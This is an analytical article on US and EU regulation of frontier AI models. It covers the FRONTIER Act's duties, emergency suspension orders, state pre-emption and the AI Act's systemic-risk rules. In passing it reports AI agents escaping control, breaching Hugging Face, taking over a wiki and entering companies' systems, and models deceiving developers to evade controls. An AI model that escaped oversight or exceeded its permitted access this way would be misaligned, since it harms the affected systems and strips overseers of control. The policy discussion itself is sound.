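| Suspension | The developer switches off the service | The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work |

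### Open weights

The last row matters most. Suppose 10,000 people download a model in its first week, and the government then orders everyone to delete it. If 99% obey, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make thousands more.

The emergency orders in Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act show how little a law can do once people have downloaded a model's weights. An order against a model also covers versions made by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Someone who downloaded the weights earlier and has no dealings with the developer could apparently keep using them. Congress could extend the orders to such people, but officials would not know who they were, and many would live abroad.

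Any effective control therefore has to come before publication. The bill lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk and a new public report, even if the developer has already offered the same model as a service. The bill does not require anyone to approve the release.

Running a model as a service before publishing its weights gives the developer a second chance to find a problem. Suppose that tests before release catch 80% of dangerous models, and that monitoring and suspension would stop three-quarters of the rest before they did serious harm. If developers run the models themselves, 5% of the dangerous ones get past both defences (0.2 × 0.25). If developers publish the weights at once, 20% get through. A developer could reduce the difference by running a model as a service for some months and publishing the weights only if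 nothing alarming happened.

Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internal workings without the developer's permission, and let customers keep a product that no supplier or government can switch off. For models well behind the frontier, these benefits probably outweigh the loss of control, because people can already download something just as capable. The case for delaying release is strongest when a model can do something dangerous that no published model can.

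### Duties of frontier developers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill sets some basic duties for every developer above the compute threshold and adds more for two higher tiers, "large" and "very large" developers, which it defines by revenue and spending.

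All frontier developers would have to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later.

Developers would also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. These rules would also apply to unreleased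 models.

The bill does not define "loss of control", which could let companies avoid reporting less dramatic cases. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count as loss of control. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report the agents that took over a German wiki, since the company could argue that the agents had only posted on a website.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains which risks would worry them, how they test for those risks, how they protect their models' weights, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Large developers also send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

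A yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Very large developers must therefore also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed body that judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Weighing a model's risks against its benefits is an odd standard for a safety inspector. If a verifier thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths a year, the verifier has to compare those deaths with the value of faster medical research and cheaper software. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about either side of that comparison, and the people who would die are not necessarily the ones who benefit. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to apply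 and would stop a company from justifying a greater danger by pointing to a more useful product.

The timetable is more convincing, because repeated assessment suits a changing product much better than a single review before release does. A verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether that response is adequate. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report that within a week. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

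The July bill is less clear about what happens when a developer ignores the verifier's advice. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found this weakness in the June discussion draft, and the bill only partly fixes it. A developer can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not answering its report, but the bill sets no express penalty for answering on time and then leaving the problem unfixed. It tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap. But Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read large powers into general instructions, and he wanted Congress to write the penalty into the law.

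### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A narrow order could close a model to the public but leave it open to security teams at hospitals, or allow general use once the developer had added a particular safeguard.

The Secretary can serve a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip the warning if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect immediately.

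The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final order replaces it first. A developer that asks earlier may get its model back earlier, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

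At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must give the developer the information behind it. However, the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, decides whether the evidence is adequate.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself violates the Constitution. In the example, no judge could examine the evidence before 10 April, 40 days after the shutdown. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, it seems that no judge could ever examine the evidence. The bill makes abuse harder by requiring materially different facts for a second provisional order against the same activity, but 45 days is a long time to be off the market when new models appear every few weeks.

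The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge may set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether the agency reasoned properly from the evidence, and do not substitute their own view of the risk. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. A developer that disobeys it can face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

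### Commerce or a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describe it, a judge would decide before the shutdown rather than after it. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to a different department. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the Act would authorise the government to "shut down or restrict" risky models.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
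|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Certain catastrophic incidents |
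| Other federal agencies | Cannot restrict a model on the same ground | Cannot suspend a model | No similar limit reported |

The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring. A company that had published a model's weights could not shut down other people's copies.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making shutdowns difficult, since the government shut off one of the company's models in June. But there are good reasons to require a judge's approval. A judge has no stake in AI policy and can't gain by favouring one company over another. Officials who must persuade a judge also have to organise their evidence before they act.

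An attack like the one on Hugging Face can unfold within hours, and neither a Secretary nor a judge is likely to hear of it, understand it and issue an order in that time. Only the company's own monitoring can stop such an attack. A government order is more useful for preventing a company from restarting a dangerous system, and a few days' delay matters less for that. This weakens the main argument for leaving the decision to the Secretary, which is speed.

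A more serious problem is that judges may lack the expertise to weigh secret evidence about a pathogen. They may defer to the government on everything or demand a certainty that nobody can provide. One compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would be fast enough for an emergency and would prevent a 45-day shutdown without review.

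Anthropic's proposal is broader than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. A start-up that builds such a model and spends that much on research would therefore have the full set of duties even with no sales, while the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers would not cover it.

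### Dangers that build up slowly

The nonprofit Fathom wants officials to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent, but the bill's definition is looser than "imminent" suggests. It covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away.

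Under that reading, a Secretary could suspend almost any model that might one day help someone build a weapon. A court could instead decide that the section applies only in an emergency, because it concerns emergency orders. The second reading seems more likely to prevail, because the bill lets the Secretary skip the warning when a risk's "imminence" leaves no time for one. That exception would make little sense if the harm could be years away.

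On that narrower reading, the power could miss a danger that is small at any one time. Suppose a widely used model has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe in any 90-day period. Ten years contain about 40 such periods, so the chance over the decade is

1 − 0.997^40 ≈ 11%.

An 11% chance of a catastrophe is a good reason to change or withdraw a model. But the Secretary would have to justify each 90-day order separately, and a 0.3% risk over 90 days does not look like an emergency.

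Suspension also gets harder as more people depend on a model. Shutting a model down in its first month might inconvenience a few thousand customers. Five years later, hospitals may use it to schedule operations and electricity companies to balance the grid, so switching it off could cause deaths. By the time the danger is obvious enough to meet a strict test, the Secretary may be unwilling to act. Neither reading would cover harm from many small incidents, because the bill counts the deaths and damage from each incident separately.

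Congress could broaden the trigger, but that would make it easier to use the power arbitrarily. If the Secretary could suspend any model whose risks seemed to be growing, almost every frontier model would qualify. Officials could then suspend a model because its maker had criticised the president or because a rival had lobbied them, and that motive would be hard to prove in court.

It would be better to add milder powers for less urgent risks. A mistaken order to fix a specified weakness within 60 days would do much less damage than a mistaken shutdown, so the law could allow such orders on weaker evidence. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment and the Secretary suspend a model. It lacks a clear power between the two to make a developer carry out the verifier's recommendations. Such a power would suit slowly growing risks because the government could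 use it without showing that disaster was near.

### Two interventions in June 2026

A real case supports the worry about arbitrary use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model with hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. In practice, as Bullock explains, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The department also restricted Mythos 5.

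A bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The department fully rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to revisit the matter. Accounts differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the standoff had affected AI politics in Washington and around the world.

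Bullock does not take a position on whether the shutdown was wise, which depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He criticizes the government for seeming surprised by the problem, for responding with powers that Congress had not designed for AI models, and for giving Anthropic no due process.

The administration dealt with OpenAI more informally. In June it asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, so that access would expand one customer at a time. Staged access is a sensible precaution for a model that is good at hacking, and a request is much less drastic than a shutdown. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product may not feel able to refuse. With a request, the company also has nothing to appeal against, and the public has no written reason to examine.

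The FRONTIER Act would have improved the procedure in the Fable 5 case. Commerce would have had to state a basis for the order, list the conditions for lifting it and inform Congress within three days. Anthropic could have seen the evidence and asked for a hearing. But only developers can ask for one, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech could not have. The shutdown would also have fallen within the 45 days of a provisional order, so Anthropic would have had no right to have a judge review the evidence.

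To stop officials from bypassing its procedure, the bill would make Section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit applies only when that risk is the reason for the restriction. The Commerce Department could say that it wanted to keep a sensitive technology away from foreigners and that no catastrophe was imminent. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason. Congress could prevent this by applying the same procedure to any order that takes a frontier model off the market for national security reasons.

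### The state laws and pre-emption

Three states already have laws on frontier models. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the authorities about serious incidents. Bullock calls their transparency rules substantially identical.

| Law | Outside audit | Officials' power to demand more detail |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Little; a company can comply with a vague document |
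| New York's RAISE Act | No | Some, through rules from the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | No explicit power to make rules |

Bullock's example of a vague document is the framework from Elon Musk's xAI, which describes the company's precautions only in general terms but still satisfies California law. Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also notes. Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verifiers would work but does not require companies to use them.

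Under the Illinois law, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the law requires only "demonstrated competence" and work that follows generally accepted standards. Auditors who cause the least trouble are therefore likely to win the most business, a weakness that Bullock doubts a state government can fix. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words for its yearly audit, so the criticism applies there too, although the bill forbids payments that depend on the result.

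The federal verifiers would have a better reason to be strict, since they could lose their licence if models they had verified were inadequately protected. But the bill also makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Bullock saw the possibility of a lawsuit as the only check on lax auditors in the Illinois law. Without that check, the strictness of the federal verifiers would depend almost entirely on the Commerce Department's willingness to revoke licences.

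Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The June discussion draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers related to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws on matters such as fraud. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to displace. California could argue from the word "new" that SB 53 survives because it came first, though the sponsors clearly intended otherwise.

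Supporters want one set of rules. The FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, said 50 different state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, also backed that draft.

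Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, rejected any attempt to restrict states' ability to act. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that state lawmakers had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

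The patchwork argument is weak for now, because a company that complies with one of the three state laws has done most of the work of complying with the other two. It would be stronger if a dozen states adopted conflicting rules. Bullock thought trading these state laws for strong federal rules on the same subjects would be a very reasonable compromise, and the July bill comes close to that. But unlike the June draft, it sets no date on which the states would get their powers back.

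The pre-emption clause would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have up to a year after that to publish a federal framework. If the clause displaces the existing state laws, for some months no law would require a framework. Congress could easily fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

A more lasting worry is that the federal government might not enforce its own law. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But they could not start a case while the U.S. Attorney General was suing over the same violation, so a weak federal lawsuit could delay a stronger state case.

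Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including a company's staff, could confidentially report a safety incident to the Commerce Department. But an employee who thought that a framework was a sham, or that a lawful project was dangerous, would have no confidential way to report it and no new protection against dismissal. The omission is serious because outsiders learned about several of this year's problems only when the companies or journalists revealed them.

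### The voluntary accord

The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers some of the same issues. It has no legal force, but it left open the possibility of later regulation, according to AP.

Voluntary audits can start sooner than a new law could require them, and companies may learn which methods work. But the accord gives nobody the power to withdraw a model, so a company could keep selling one that an auditor had reported as dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

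Senator Elizabeth Warren said this week that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had shown why technology executives cannot police themselves. Her example concerns a chipmaker, so it supports checking chip exports more than auditing AI models, for which the developers' own record is more relevant. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful and their reasoning less clear. If she is right, voluntary audits will become less adequate over time even if every company keeps its word.

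### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, up from five at its introduction, but Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote it, may soon split over Trahan's revision. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add the rules on recursive self-improvement and expand incident reporting. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

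Under Trahan's version, federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. This would meet the main objection from unions and safety groups, but it would also remove the uniform standard that attracted Republicans and much of the industry. The minimum may also be hard to apply, because one law can be stricter than another in some ways and weaker in others. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but set very small fines, a court would have to decide whether the state law was less strict than a federal law with a 72-hour deadline and large fines.

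Even with the new Democratic majorities, Trahan may need Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House, where they have 259 seats, and 11 short in the Senate, where they have 56. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

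Several proposals are competing for the same votes. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead model testing. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report material safety incidents, including loss of control over agents and unsafe self-improvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a seat in the House, favours safety standards with independent verification and fines.

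Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the superintelligence ban and a pause on advanced AI to be the Democrats' priority from the first day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions of the ban are still in committee. During the pause, The Standard reports, companies could not modify or fine-tune covered systems, although the bar on deployment would apply only to unreleased ones. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, a company that found a dangerous fault in a released model could withdraw it but could not fix it by further training.

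Congress also has to decide who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions.

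States may legislate before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and many candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. Purser expects new state laws to put pressure on Congress to make a deal. More state laws would give companies a stronger reason to accept federal rules in exchange for pre-emption, but Democrats would have more to lose by agreeing to pre-emption.

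## The European Union's binding rules for models with systemic risk

The European Union already has binding rules of the kind Congress is still debating. Developers have had to follow the AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and they have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the Union, so many of the developers they affect are American.

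### One model, from plan to release

The first training run of the model in the earlier calculation uses 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26 but six times the European one. Article 51 of the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and a model with such capabilities counts as having systemic risk.

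The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can amend the threshold to keep up with the technology, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise their threshold but not lower it. The Commission is now reviewing its threshold, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

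Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Suppose a company reserves chips on 1 February for a 90-day training run that starts on 1 March. If it knows the size of the run when it reserves the chips, the notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^25 operations after 15 days, on 16 March, so a deadline based only on that event would be 30 March.

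The company can argue in its notice that this particular model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the category and the four duties in Article 55 apply. RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces them. The table lists the duties in the order they would begin for this model.

| Duty | What the developer must do | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release or use | During development, on the article's wording |
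| Security | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | Once there is a model to protect |
| Evaluation | Run state-of-the-art tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Before release |
| Incident reporting | Record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay | After release for certain; lawyers dispute whether it starts earlier |

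Article 55 gives no starting dates. The clearest guidance is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which help courts interpret it but create no duties. They call for evaluation "in particular" before a model's first release and for security throughout its life. They also refer to serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use.

The company also has the duties of every developer of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of its training data. It would still have the duties for systemic risk if it published the model's weights.

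### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details, and they wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs the Code promises to follow a set procedure.

The developer first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk. The framework is due within four weeks of the notice to the Commission, which in the example is by 15 March, two weeks into training. The developer defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and states which safeguards each tier requires. It also chooses when to run quick tests during development, for example after a certain amount of computation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025)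 shows what such a document might look like for an invented company, with sections on monitoring after release, outside assessors and who is responsible for each risk.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

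The last has no equivalent in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model may pose, including risks to fundamental rights.

Before release, the developer writes a model report that describes the model, gives the test results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must normally also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has called outside testing an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 does not mention outside testers, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own tests are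 enough.

If the example model goes on sale on 1 October, the AI Office should have the report by that day. The developer can send the full version up to 15 working days later if it supplies a shorter one on time. It must then monitor the model in use. For its most capable models, it must also generally update the report at least every six months, which in this example means by 1 April. It must update the report sooner if new evidence seriously weakens its reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe.

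The Code also defines "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The FRONTIER Act's general 72-hour limit is stricter for all of these except infrastructure disruptions.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

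Signing the Code changes how a company can show that it complies, but not its legal duties, which bind Meta as much as OpenAI. A signatory can point to the Code, while other companies must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The main advantages of signing are less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

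### What a developer decides for itself

The Act does not require companies to get government approval before training or releasing a model. In the example, the company can start training on 1 March even if nobody in Brussels has read its notice, and it can release the model on 1 October even if nobody has read its report. The Act also sets no limit on the size of a training run.

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies each find that their model gives a biology graduate modest help with making a pathogen. One company's framework requires it to delay release, while the other's allows release with filters in place. Both could be following the Code, which commits signatories to stop only when a risk is unacceptable by their own criteria. The Commission could challenge the second company's judgement, but probably after the model was in use.

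A European developer has more freedom before release than it would under the American AI Security Act, the Gottheimer bill that would make developers wait for a government review. It has less freedom after release, because it must keep its assessment up to date and the Commission can intervene at any time.

### How far the rules reach into testing and internal use

The Act is least clear about the stage at which this year's incidents happened. Besides the research exclusion in Article 3, Article 2(8) takes research and development on models that have not yet reached the market out of the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development at all, according to The New Indian Express' *EU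 vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

The Commission disagrees. One of its officials said that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the Union market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A duty that begins with the escape comes too late, because a developer needs to assess the risk of an escape before it happens. People familiar with the Commission's plans gave a more coherent account in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which implies that the duty existed before the incidents.

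The text of the Act gives some support to the view that it applies before a model is released. Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model, and Article 52 can require a notice before training begins. Neither provision would make much sense otherwise. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a start-up that has never released anything could argue that it is not yet a provider.

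The Commission's case is probably strongest for models that were already on sale. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the Union when the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, an exclusion for work done before a model reaches the market would be a poor defence. The case is weakest for the research prototype that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never intended to release. The Act's research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory, not an accidental escape.

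Recital 97 exempts a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's duties, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats this. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

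If an unreleased model writes much of the code behind a commercial chatbot, a regulator could reasonably call it essential to the service. A model that only runs experiments for the company's researchers is a harder case, because it may fall under both recital 97 and the research exclusion. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's published guidelines on such questions are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

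### The Commission's powers

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines, which has been in force since 10 August.

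The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, which is the intermediate step that the FRONTIER Act lacks. If an evaluation raised serious and substantiated concerns about a model's filters, the Commission could order better filters and leave the model on sale.

A developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum fine is €900 million, or about 11 days of sales, for a company with a turnover of €30 billion, and €15 million, or about 55 days of sales, for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

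For large companies, a fine may matter less than an order to stop. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than big fines in the first year, and thinks the disruption from those orders could hurt more than a single penalty.

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or later, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Article 91*, an official text that marks every change the Omnibus made, shows no change to the power to request information.

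The AI Office can now also inspect premises and interview people, but only when it investigates certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes no similar power over the models themselves, so inspectors might be able to visit a developer to investigate its chatbot but not the model behind it.

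### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, who represents some of the developers concerned, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked developers of leading models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The requests did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

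The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could even recall models. In mid-October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

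On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. But Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the new questions.

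The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests and was studying the answers. It has not yet fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules.

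The follow-up questions came 118 days after the breach of Hugging Face began. That is slow compared with an attack that took hours, but the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first three weeks of that period. No American agency has a comparable general power to demand answers from every frontier developer.

### Whether self-assessment makes the rules weak

The most serious criticism is that the Act leaves developers to judge themselves. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made this argument in an open letter to European leaders in November. Uuk reports that they object to the most demanding duties depending on companies' own declarations. They want the Union to be able to check claims about computation and test results independently, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

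The critics got good evidence in the autumn, when Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission replies that it does not have to take the companies' word. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. It has a scientific panel of 60 experts and has opened an anonymous channel for developers' employees and contractors to report problems. American critics wanted such a channel in the FRONTIER Act. Businesses that build on a model can also complain about its developer, but the public complaints tool does not cover the duties in Article 55.

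How much the Commission can check depends on its staff and its access to models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office employs around 125 people, and that 36 of them worked in its evaluation unit in July. If ten developers each updated their reports on two leading models every six months, there would be 40 reports a year, or about one for each member of the unit. The staff could read them all carefully but repeat only a few of the tests, since good tests can take months to build.

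Getting access to models may be the harder problem. It took months for the Union to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. The Commission could keep an untested model off the European market, but that would not protect Europeans from an agent attacking their computers from a laboratory in California.

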